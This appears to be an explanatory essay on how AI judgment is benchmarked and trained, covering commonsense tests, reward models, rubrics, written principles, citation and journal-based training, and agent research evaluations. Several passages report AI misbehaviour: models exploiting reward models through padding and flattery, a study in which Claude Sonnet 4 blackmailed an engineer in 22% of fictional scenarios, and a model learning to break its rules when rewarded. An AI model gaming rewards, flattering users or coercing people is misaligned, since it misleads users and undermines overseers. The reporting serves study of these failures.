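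The paper also overstates the problem. It reports that GLM-5.1 went ahead 86% of the time after noticing, but this leaves out the times when it noticed and properly objected. Including those lowers the figure to about 56% for GLM-5.1, and from 53% to about 17% for Claude Opus 4.7.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) used a wider range of traps. In one of its 100 questions, someone whose internet connection is down asks whether to google the solution or phone the provider. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 39.7%, while GPT-5.4 scored 70.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.3% when it reasoned at length before answering. That reasoning added only about three points overall, and it lowered the model's score on some kinds of question.

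All eight models failed three questions every time. They may share a gap in their knowledge, or the official answers may be doubtful, and it is hard to tell which without a formal human baseline. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the stated total of 300 responses per model implies three. The number of runs affects how to interpret the consistency scores, which count the questions a model got right every time. A model with an 80% chance of answering a question correctly would get it right three times in a row 51% of the time, but ten times in a row only 11% of the time.

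The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in these studies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from April 2026, so the studies don't show how well the models of late 2026 do. Most of the evidence suggests that earlier models had knowledge they didn't use. Training that rewards a model for applying what it knows might help, as it did with the sour-milk questions.

### How much people disagree

All of these tests rely on people agreeing on the right answer, which is a safe enough assumption for the car wash question but less so for others. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) surveyed 2,046 people about 4,407 statements. Each person saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. Of the 21 people who judged "Eighty percent of success is showing up",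 12 agreed, so a benchmark that labeled the statement true would mark the other nine wrong.

The researchers therefore scored people and models by how well they matched the majority:

score = √(consensus × awareness)

Consensus is how often someone's own view matches the majority's, and awareness is how often they correctly predict the majority view. Someone who agreed with the majority 80% of the time and predicted its view 85% of the time would have a combined score of about 82%. The best of the 35 models, Mixtral-8x22B, scored roughly the same, higher than 64.5% of the people. Twenty-five models scored below the human median. Most of the 35 are now old, so their ranking matters less than the method.

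Nguyen and colleagues also measured how widely people shared each belief. When they split the participants into two random halves, the two sets of results correlated at only 0.60. The best model's estimates correlated with the full sample's results at 0.43. If anything, this comparison favors the model, because each half has fewer people and so is noisier than the full sample.

However, this score measures agreement with the majority, which can differ from good sense. A model loses marks for doubting a proverb that most people like, even if its doubts are sound. Flan-T5-XXL, an early and fairly small model, scored about as well as GPT-4, though few people would choose it for a practical task such as planning a trip. Models' scores also weren't clearly related to how much people preferred them in conversation (the correlation was 0.22, which could easily be chance).

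People agreed more about facts than about opinions, and more about the physical world than about social life. A single answer key is therefore easier to defend for questions about trophies and suitcases than for questions about dealing with people. Sensible people differ on questions like whether to tell the client that the colleague has been ill, so a model that always gave the designer's preferred answer would be matching the designer's judgment. For such questions, a tester could record the spread of human answers and check whether the model can predict it, including how it differs between countries.

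### Whether benchmark scores predict anything

People who choose a model by its commonsense score presumably expect it to do better at other tasks that need common sense. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested this expectation on 23 models from six families. They used four popular benchmarks: WinoGrande, HellaSwag (how everyday situations continue), Social IQa and PIQA. They also used a reworked version of each, with bad questions removed or wording changed. They had helped make the reworded WinoGrande.

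They then gave the same models eight other tasks, including false-belief stories, indirect requests, sarcasm and judging whether a sequence of physical events is possible. They ranked the models on each benchmark and each task, and measured the correlation between each benchmark's ranking and each task's. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Benchmark scores clearly predicted performance on only two of the eight tasks, the false-belief stories and the physical sequences. They predicted performance on sarcasm less consistently, and on some tasks, models that scored higher on a benchmark tended to do worse. On average, the top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task shared little more than one model. Social benchmarks weren't reliably better at predicting performance on social tasks either.

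Even the successful predictions might only reflect that bigger and better models do well at everything. When Gevers and Daelemans allowed for a model's size, its family and its scores in subjects such as algebra and grammar, no correlation remained statistically significant. In another test, they used data from five model families to predict the scores of the sixth. Size and the other scores alone predicted accuracy on the false-belief stories less well than guessing the average, but with the commonsense scores added, the predictions explained about 48% of the variation. So the benchmarks provide some useful information, but about fewer abilities than their names suggest.

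The study's small samples make a real relation harder to find. It covered only 23 models, which leaves little to compare after adjusting for so many other factors. Some tasks were also small, and one had only 31 questions, so a model that gets half of such questions right on average could easily score nine percentage points too high or too low. The results also may not apply to a large commercial model that reasons before it replies, because the researchers tested only openly available models with at most 72 billion weights and scored them on the probabilities they gave to set answers.

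Even so, the results cast doubt on using these benchmarks to measure common sense in general. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, for instance, relies partly on PIQA to test for common sense. Cleaning up the benchmarks' questions didn't make them better overall at predicting performance on the other tasks. Rewording WinoGrande noticeably changed how the models ranked, and its correlation with the false-belief stories fell from 0.88 to 0.35. If both versions measured the same understanding of the same situations, the new wording should have mattered less.

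### Designing a better test

Suppose a consultancy wants to test whether a model would detect that a market study arriving on the 30th is too late for a board meeting on the 14th of the same month. The prompt should include both dates among other details and ask for an email to the client, without asking whether the dates conflict. A second version should move the meeting to the following month and change nothing else. A good model would raise the problem only in the first email.

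Each version needs several wordings, since a model may have learned to react to one phrase. The tester should also run every wording many times, with the settings and full prompt that the consultancy will use. Jo's results show that a model can answer perfectly with a short prompt and fail with a long one. Thirty correct runs would make a failure rate above 10% unlikely, because a model that failed 10% of the time would pass all thirty only about 4% of the time.

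People should answer the same questions, with enough time and some check that they have read the questions. If a third of experienced consultants think the first email needn't mention the meeting, the answer key is wrong or the question is too vague. The final human score should come from people who haven't helped to choose the questions, which would avoid the bias in CORE-100's human score.

Finally, the questions should be newer than the model's training data. The Winograd sentences and their answers were on the web for years, and the car wash question has been there since February 2026. A tester can write new cases and record a digital fingerprint of them before testing any model, as Li and colleagues did, to prove that nobody adjusted the questions to suit the results. But sending the questions to a commercial model gives its developer a copy, so testing the next model may require new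 ones.

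## Training judgment when no answer can be checked

Nearly everyone agrees that you should drive to the car wash, so a developer can use that question for training as well as testing. But there is no agreed answer on whether a consultant should phone a client today about a late market study or wait until Thursday for a firm date.

### The verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, points out that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve but moments to check. Other tasks are the reverse. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it's good for people would take years. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He lists five properties that make a task verifiable, and the call to the client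 does badly on all of them:

| Property | Computer program with unit tests | Call to the client |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good result is | Mostly | Experienced consultants differ |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | The contract may not come up for renewal until next year |
| Many checks can run at once | Thousands | There is one client and one call |
| The check closely tracks quality | If the tests are thorough | The client may leave because of budget cuts |
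| Results can be ranked | By the share of tests passed | She renews or she doesn't |

The law is only a rule of thumb. Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have now solved most of them. But he says benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the history of popular benchmarks can't show much about tasks that are hard to verify.

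Wei adds that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a set of test cases, can make a task easier to check. Developers can also prepare to check judgment by collecting people's comparisons, writing criteria in advance or finding old cases whose results are now known. Each method provides a quick score, but the score is only a proxy for good judgment, and training will tend to raise it whether or not the judgment improves.

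### Learning from people's preferences

The most common proxy comes from asking people which of two answers they prefer. A reward model gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer a to answer b depends on the difference between the scores:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r_a − r_b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b)))

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to an email that opens with the new delivery date and 0.4 to one that opens with excuses. The difference of 0.8 corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.69 that a rater will prefer the first email. If the rater does, the loss, or training penalty, is −ln 0.69, about 0.37. If the rater prefers the excuses, the loss is −ln 0.31, about 1.17. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, which widens the gap between the scores in the first case and narrows it in the second. Adding ten to both scores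 would leave the probability and the loss unchanged, so the scores indicate which email people are likely to prefer but not whether either is good.

The formula also works poorly when people disagree for good reasons. If 60% of clients would rather get bad news by phone and 40% by email, the best-fitting score gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of the phone. Much of a good consultant's judgment lies in telling these two kinds of client apart, but a model that maximises its score will recommend phoning everyone unless its prompt contains something that distinguishes them.

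Once developers use the scores as rewards, the trained model starts to learn to exploit the reward model's errors, which commonly include overrating length. Perhaps raters liked longer emails because they contained more useful detail, and the reward model learned to add 0.2 points for every extra hundred words. The trained model can then add 500 words of reassurance to the email full of excuses. This raises its score from 0.4 to 1.4, above the better email's 1.2, without making it more useful to the client.

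Flattery works in a similar way. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a reward model may learn to score agreement highly. A manager who asks whether it's all right to leave the call until Thursday will then hear that it is. This is especially harmful to judgment, since good advice often means telling people they are wrong.

Choosing emails by score also favors those whose scores are too high. Suppose each score is the email's real quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If a model writes 100 emails and the consultant sends the one with the highest score, its real quality and its error will each be about 1.8 standard deviations above average. Judged by its score, the email will therefore seem twice as far above average as it really is.

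Quality still improves in that example, but reinforcement learning can make it worse by leading a model to write things unlike anything the raters saw, where the reward model's errors may be much larger. The score then keeps rising while quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model's answers drift away from the original model's. This limits how far the model can exploit errors in the reward, but it doesn't correct those errors.

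### Two correct emails

A reward model can do well on many tests just by spotting mistakes. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench to test how well reward models choose between texts with no obvious mistakes. They had 20 language models write poems, stories, speeches, apology letters and other pieces, and removed those with serious errors of grammar or fact. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, mainly for creativity and style. The researchers kept 1,800 pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in which at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the lengths weren't too different.

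Four ordinary reward models, which output only a score, chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. Fourteen general language models also did little better than chance, averaging 53.9%. Reward models reach about 95% on an older test that emphasises safety, factual errors and following instructions.

Three reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose did better. The best scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, though the three averaged only about 65%. Ying and colleagues suggest that judging subjective quality may require this kind of reasoning. But another of the three, of about the same size as the best, scored only 56.8% in English, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 48.1%. The best model's success probably owes more to how it was trained than to its reasoning.

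The test has some flaws. The preferred English texts varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones, so the researchers matched length only loosely. Two of the ordinary reward models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying mistake, although leaving out one of the models raises the average only to 53.5%. The researchers emphasize how widely scores vary between genres, but some of the biggest swings are in Chinese poetry, where nearly all the scores are multiples of one-eleventh, so there were probably only about eleven pairs.

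The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, a reward model that reliably detects a wrong date in an email could do little better than chance at choosing between two correct emails.

### Rubrics and model graders

A rubric replaces the question of which answer is better with several narrower ones. Suppose the consultant asks a model for a memo to her manager about how to tell the client. A person or another model could grade it like this:

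| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Recommends one course of action in the first paragraph | 2 |
| Gives the old and new delivery dates | 2 |
| Compares at least two options | 2 |
| Names the main risk and says how to reduce it | 2 |
| Fits on one page and avoids jargon | 2 |

A memo that recommends calling today and one that recommends waiting until Thursday could both get full marks. If the client sends papers to her board on Wednesday, waiting is a serious mistake, but the rubric has no line about that. The person writing the rubric could add one only if she noticed the problem herself, and noticing it is the hard part of the task.

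This is less of a drawback in training, because experts can write detailed rubrics for past cases, and a model that practises on thousands of them may learn to look for similar problems in new ones. But the model may also learn easy ways to earn points. For example, it can satisfy the third criterion by comparing its recommendation with an absurd alternative, such as never telling the client. Adding up points can also hide a serious mistake, since a memo with the wrong delivery date still gets 8 out of 10. A rubric can prevent this by giving no points to any memo with such a mistake.

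Model graders also make mistakes, as GPT-5.4 did when it marked answers to the edited commonsense questions. So the developer should have experts grade a sample of the same memos, including some that score well but give bad advice.

Written criteria may also leave out much of what experts base their judgments on. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether 11 leading models could sort descriptions of management research into four groups by the standing of the journal that published it. The prompt included experts' criteria for originality and usefulness. On average, the models were right 31.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The study only tested criteria in a prompt, though, and training a model with a rubric might work better.

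### Written principles

Developers can also write down what they want a model to care about and train it to apply those principles. Anthropic has published a long document of this kind for its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) weighs clear rules against good judgment. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and transparent, and that they make violations easier to spot and a model harder to manipulate. But people who write rules can't foresee every situation, and a model that follows a rule rigidly may defeat the rule's purpose.

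Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to rules, partly because they think Claude is capable enough to be treated like an experienced professional, who doesn't need a checklist. They also argue that training on a narrow rule can affect other behaviour. If Claude had to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when it didn't help, it might learn that it is the kind of system that puts avoiding blame ahead of helping people. They still prefer rules when mistakes would do great harm, when a model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate it. The constitution therefore includes some absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping with biological weapons.

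An earlier version of Claude's constitution was a list of standalone principles. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, the company now thinks that models need to understand the reasons for a principle to apply it in new situations. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses the new constitution to generate training data and rank responses.

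Anthropic's researchers have published some evidence that training works better when it includes the reasons for good behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional situations where an AI agent could pursue its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving properly in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also included the assistant's reasoning about ethics and its values, and to about 1% with more of these examples.

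A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, worked equally well, even though these situations were quite different from those in the test. Most of the improvement came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also tried using Anthropic's preference model to select examples of good behaviour, but this worked even worse than their first attempt. They think the preference model was poor at judging how an assistant should behave in such situations.

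Another Anthropic study, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. The researchers first trained models on documents discussing a set of principles, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been given.

There is also evidence against relying on explanations. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that a small open model learned to break its rules when later training rewarded it for doing so, and that giving reasons for the rules made little difference.

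These studies suggest that explaining principles to a model can affect how it behaves in new situations, provided that later rewards don't contradict those principles. The studies are weaker evidence about judgment, meaning the choice between reasonable options. Nearly everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't blackmail an engineer, so the researchers could measure their success. Principles such as honesty and care would stop a model from inventing an excuse for the late study, but they don't determine whether the consultant should tell the client that her colleague has been ill.

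### Citations as a reward

Communities also leave records of what they valued, such as citations in science. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citation counts to train models to judge research ideas in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matching papers from the same field and about the same time. In each pair, one paper had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. About 83% of the pairs were from physics.

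The model saw the titles and abstracts of both papers, wrote out its reasoning and predicted which paper had more citations. Reinforcement learning gave it a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers already knew the citation counts, so they could check each prediction automatically, which nobody could have done when the papers came out a few years earlier.

In the tests, models saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and had to choose correctly both times to score. A model that guessed at random would score 25%, and one that always picked the first paper would score zero. The table gives results, in per cent, for two models, one with about 4 billion weights and the other with about 30 billion. For the last row, the researchers trained separate versions on computer science papers only.

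| Test | 4B before | 4B after | 30B before | 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 58.1 | 77.3 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 64.7 | 80.9 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 65.3 | 79.4 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention | 70.5 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 86.3 |
| Citations in physics, after training on computer science only | 51.8 | 60.6 | 64.4 | 70.9 |

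Accuracy on 2025 papers was as good as on earlier ones. It also improved when the researchers counted only papers published after the original models were released, so the models can't just have remembered which papers became famous. But the citation tests were easier than the training. For papers up to 2024, the two papers in each test pair differed by at least 32 citations and by at least 50%, so the tests left out the close decisions where judgment matters most.

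The special training also gave the 30B model little advantage over the best general model. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on papers up to 2024, about a point lower than the 30B model, and did better in computer science. Some of the gains in smaller models came from learning to ignore the order of the papers. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, rose from 5%, far below what guessing would give, to 62%.

How much training in one field helped in others varied between models. After training on computer science alone, the two models in the table improved in physics only about two-fifths as much as they did after training on all fields. Two older models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, did about as well in the other fields after training on computer science as after training on all fields. Some of what makes a paper successful therefore seems to be common to many fields.

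Tong and colleagues then used the 4B judge to train other models to propose ideas. Given a paper, a model suggested several follow-up studies, and the judge compared each suggestion with every other. An idea that won two of its three comparisons earned a reward of 0.67. After this training, a 30B model's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time, by majority vote of three large language models.

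However, using the 4B model as a judge before training it on citations still produced a win rate of 73%, so most of the improvement over 50% didn't depend on the citation data. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody has carried out the proposed studies. The training may have taught the model to propose better research, or only to describe research in a way that language models rate highly.

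### Journal decisions as labels

Gong and colleagues argue that citations are a poor guide to judgment at the time of a decision, because they build up over years, depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and aren't available to reviewers of a new idea. The researchers instead trained models on journals' publication decisions in eight social sciences. Experts sorted each field's journals into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". The researchers then reduced each article to its research question and theoretical framing, leaving out the methods, results, authors and journal, and the models had to predict the journal's tier.

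The training was simpler than in the citation study. The model trained on about 2,100 to 5,600 examples per field, each with the correct label, and learned to make that label more probable without writing out any reasoning. Training three models in all eight fields took about $80 in fees and 72 hours on a high-end processor. The test articles all came out after June 2025.

The best model for each field scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology. Management was the only field in which the researchers also tested people, namely 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 junior researchers. These are the main results for its 120 test articles:

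| Who or what predicted the tier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 |
| 11 leading models, average | 31.1 |
| Individual experts, average | 36.2 |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning to reason first | 40.3 |
| Majority of experts, ignoring ties | 41.6 |
| Model trained on articles from 2015–2020 | 46.7 |
| Best model trained on recent articles | 59.2 |

The comparison with experts is less impressive than it looks. Only about three experts rated each article, so the majority was usually two people. The experts gave their opinion of each idea, while the models had been trained to predict where such ideas get published. An expert who calls an idea weak is marked wrong if a leading journal published it, even if she's right. And because the descriptions left out the methods and results, nobody could tell whether a promising idea had led to a good study.

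The leading models scored low partly because of where they drew the lines between tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the articles in one tier, and six of the 11 models never chose "limited". Gong and colleagues attribute this leniency to training on human preferences, a plausible explanation that they didn't test. When the models had to pick which of two articles came from a higher tier, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time and a model trained on journal decisions was right 84.3% of the time, a much smaller gap.

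The learned judgment transferred poorly between fields. Models trained only on management averaged between 32% and 38% in the other seven fields, while models trained on those fields' own journals averaged between 58% and 65%. The judgment held up better over time. The model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 still beat the expert majority on articles from 2025, although it rated too many of them exceptional. It had about a quarter fewer training examples than the model trained on recent articles, which may explain some of the difference between the two.

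Reinforcement learning worked worse than learning directly from labels, though one might expect the opposite from mathematics or programming. Gong and colleagues suggest that this is because taste is hard to break down into steps of reasoning. But the citation study got good results from models trained to reason first, so the cause may instead be the smaller dataset or the choice of four tiers. Gong and colleagues also tried only one reinforcement learning set-up.

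### Quality or fashion?

Models trained on these records could be learning to recognise good research, or just research that resembles what is popular. In the citation study, Tong and colleagues appeal to the philosopher David Hume, who argued that the combined verdict of qualified judges can set a standard of taste. In their tests, the trained models still improved by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs linked to the same researcher and on pairs about similar topics, so they hadn't just learned to favour famous authors or popular subjects.

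However, citations also reflect fashion. The 2025 papers had been out for only about seven to nineteen months when the researchers collected the citation counts. A paper can become popular in that time, but often needs longer to prove important. The conference results are better evidence of quality, since reviewers score a paper before it has had time to attract many citations. But training on citations also made the models better at predicting online attention, which is a more direct measure of popularity. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss papers whose influence comes late.

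In the journal study, the researchers say that publication reflects a field's opinion and doesn't measure objective merit. They warn that their models may inherit a bias towards cautious work and established ideas. Their argument that the models must have learned more than superficial cues, because untrained models did no better than chance, is weak. An untrained model doesn't know which cues go with which tier, and thousands of labelled examples are a good way to teach it. Using even shorter descriptions reduced a small model's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.3%, so that model, at least, relied heavily on their wording. A larger model's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%.

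The models have probably learned a mixture of quality and fashion, since the people who cite papers and edit journals respond to both. To separate the two, researchers could test the models on papers that attracted little notice for several years and then became important. A model that ranked these papers highly from their abstracts alone, after training only on older papers, would show better judgment than the research community did at the time. Researchers could also check whether the model ranks findings higher when other scientists later replicated them.

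Using such a model could make fashion harder to detect. If editors relied on it to reject papers, its predictions would influence which papers appeared in leading journals, and the next model would learn from the editors' decisions. Editors could limit this by sending some papers to human reviewers at random, regardless of the model's predictions.

### Choosing a training signal

A developer should start with the kind of judgment the model needs and ask who or what could eventually show that it was wrong.

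| Kind of judgment | Suitable signal | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that events soon settle, as in forecasting | The recorded result | Test on events after the training data ends |
| Tone and style | Choices between pairs by the intended readers | Keep length equal and check the winners with new readers |
| Completeness and known risks | A rubric written by experts | Give no points to an answer with a serious mistake |
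| Conflicts between values in unfamiliar situations | Written principles with reasons | Keep firm rules for the worst outcomes and make sure later rewards agree |
| Promise of work that a community often sorts, such as research or grant proposals | Past selections and later influence | Match topics, test on later years and look for work that succeeded late |

Most real decisions need several of these. For the late market study, clients could compare drafts of the email, a rubric could include whether the dates are right, and written principles could rule out inventing an excuse. Deciding whether to call today or wait until Thursday is harder. Experienced consultants could compare the two options in past cases, but they may share bad habits, so the consultancy would need to check their preferences against what clients did afterwards. Few firms record this. Until the consultancy has enough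 records, a model could draft the email and point out that the board papers go out on Wednesday, while the consultant decides when to call.

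## Testing judgment in research, forecasting and delegated work

The consultancy would want to know how good a model's judgment is before letting it decide when to call the client. The outcome of each decision is an imperfect guide, because a good decision can turn out badly. A consultant might call at once, handle the conversation well and still lose the client because a new finance director has cut the budget.

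Suppose 80% of clients stay if a consultant calls early and 70% stay if she calls late. If we compare one client from each group and only one of them stays, there is a 37% chance that it is the one she called late. Her firm would need roughly 290 clients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

How well someone carries out a decision can also hide whether it was a good one. A consultant who rightly calls a client early may give the wrong delivery date, while a charming colleague may wait too long and still keep the client happy. To score judgment, a tester has to keep everything except the choice the same, or average over enough decisions for luck to even out.

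### Forks in agents' past work

AI agents make controlled comparisons easier, because the same agent can attempt the same task many times. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used records of such attempts to build TasteBench, a test of 502 decisions from software engineering and machine-learning research. They define taste as the ability to choose the better direction in a long task before the results are known.

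Some questions come from pairs of attempts that went the same way up to a point, the fork, and then took different directions, one of which led to a better result. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read both records, located the fork and wrote a neutral description of each direction. The model being tested receives the task, the work up to the fork and the two descriptions, and must pick the direction that led to the better result. Other questions come from a single attempt in which the agent failed with one direction and then succeeded with another.

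In one research task, an agent had to repair a language model after someone had damaged the numbers it uses to represent words. The agent had noticed that these numbers were too small. It could keep adjusting their scale, or retrain the damaged part and leave the rest of the model alone. Retraining lowered the model's average prediction penalty from about 10.5 to 7.4, while rescaling lowered it only to 10.1, so retraining was the correct choice.

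In the paper's terms, a model with good taste picks the direction with the higher expected result, given the work so far. But the answer key records only which direction did better on one occasion. To limit the role of luck, Pan and colleagues had four other models read the full record, including the result, and kept a question only if all four agreed with the key. They also dropped questions that all four could answer from the wording of the options alone. This left 502 of the 4,657 candidate forks.

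Two human reviewers checked a sample and agreed with the key in 170 of the 172 cases where they had a clear view, but they gave that view after seeing the results. They had also made a choice beforehand, as a test-taker would, but the paper doesn't report how often those choices were right, so we don't know how well a good engineer would do on this test. At least one answer also depends on anticipating what a hidden test happened to check, which takes some skill but which few people would call taste. In that example, the better direction was to copy five fields from a record instead of the whole record, because the test rejected anything extra.

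As in the citation tests, a model has to choose correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing scores 25%. The overall score is the average of a model's results in engineering and research. These are the scores, in per cent, for five of the 14 models:

| Model | Engineering | Research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.9 | 62.5 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 63.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.7 | 64.3 | 55.5 |
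| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6 | 54.5 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 38.5 | 48.2 | 43.3 |

The scores probably understate how often these models choose well in ordinary work, because about two-thirds of the questions come from attempts in which an agent started in the wrong direction. A model with similar tendencies will often repeat the mistake.

Accuracy depended heavily on when the deciding evidence appeared. The 14 models averaged 62% when a fact in the work so far ruled out one option, but 21% when it took a completed check or further work to settle the matter. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 80% to 22%, and letting it reason for longer made no difference.

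A score of 22% on the hardest questions may be worse than guessing, even though random answers would score about the same. A model that picked answers without insight but stuck to them when the order was reversed would be right half the time and score 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer in both orders 89% of the time across the whole test. If it was anywhere near as consistent on the hardest questions, it mostly chose the direction that failed. An experienced engineer might have done the same, since many of these questions exist because a sensible-looking idea failed. Without human scores, it's hard to separate poor judgment from surprises that nobody could have foreseen.

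### Training on hindsight

Pan and colleagues also tried to teach this kind of judgment. They gave Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, each engineering question with the right answer and had it write out its reasoning. They then trained a copy of the model to reason the same way without seeing the answer. On questions from tasks outside its training set, the copy scored 47.9%, up from 30.0% before training. That put it slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 in engineering.

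The trained model then advised an agent on 41 software tasks. The agent completed 14.6% of them without advice, 33.7% with the trained model's advice, and 39.0% with advice that was always correct. This is good evidence that better choices lead to better work, but the advice had the unusual advantage of drawing on earlier attempts at the same tasks, so it identified which decisions mattered and what the options were. It also included an instruction to run tests before submitting. The experiment didn't include random advice in the same format, which would have shown how much the choices themselves contributed.

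These training labels, unlike citations or journal decisions, come from work that an agent carried out both ways, or at least from a failure and a recovery. But the agent must be able to attempt the task again, which it can't do with the call to the client.

### Anthropic's comparison with its own researchers

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, compares Claude models' choices with those of the company's researchers. Anthropic looked at sessions in which researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had chosen the better step.

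Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure could easily be off by eight points. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better, so, as it acknowledges, this isn't a fair contest between models and people. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been a strong one, the models won only about 20% of the time.

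As a rough way to combine the two results, suppose every moment were of one kind or the other, and a model won 64% of the first kind (the detours) and 20% of the second. It would beat the researcher more than half the time overall only if over two-thirds of the researcher's steps were detours. Anthropic's researchers presumably take detours less often than that.

Another weakness is that the judge was a Claude model, which may favour suggestions that resemble its own. The 20% result is some evidence that it didn't simply favour Claude. But the judge was comparing each proposal with a step somebody had taken, and nobody carried out the proposals to see whether they would have worked. The improvement between models is more informative than either figure alone, because the models were tested on the same moments.

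### Whole research projects

Agents can already do impressive research when they have a number to improve. Anthropic describes an experiment in which agents looked for ways to have a weak model supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

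In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions without a numerical score to improve. The questions came from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

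The agents did all the engineering, from searching the literature and fixing faulty computing set-ups to running hundreds of experiments and writing complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

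The agents gave up on promising ideas too early. In the personas project, the agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five. Both agents started with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, objected that a few failed attempts to find a useful signal don't show that none exists. Both agents also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

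A model that reviewed the agents' drafts never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to a lenient outside tool that had reviewed their early drafts favorably. As with the car wash question, they had the relevant information but didn't act on it.

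The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days, so the rejections don't show that a person would have done better in the time. However, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, the AI failed in much the same ways.

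These failures are compatible with Mythos Preview's good results on single steps. Both TasteBench and Anthropic's comparison stop the work at an important point and require a decision, and TasteBench also supplies the options. In a real project, the agent has to notice for itself when to reconsider, and a model that chooses well between directions could still fail to do that.

Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, AI research will speed up, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The company also thinks taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research.

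### Scoring forecasts

Forecasting is the easiest kind of judgment to score, because events settle the questions and one forecaster can answer hundreds of them. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

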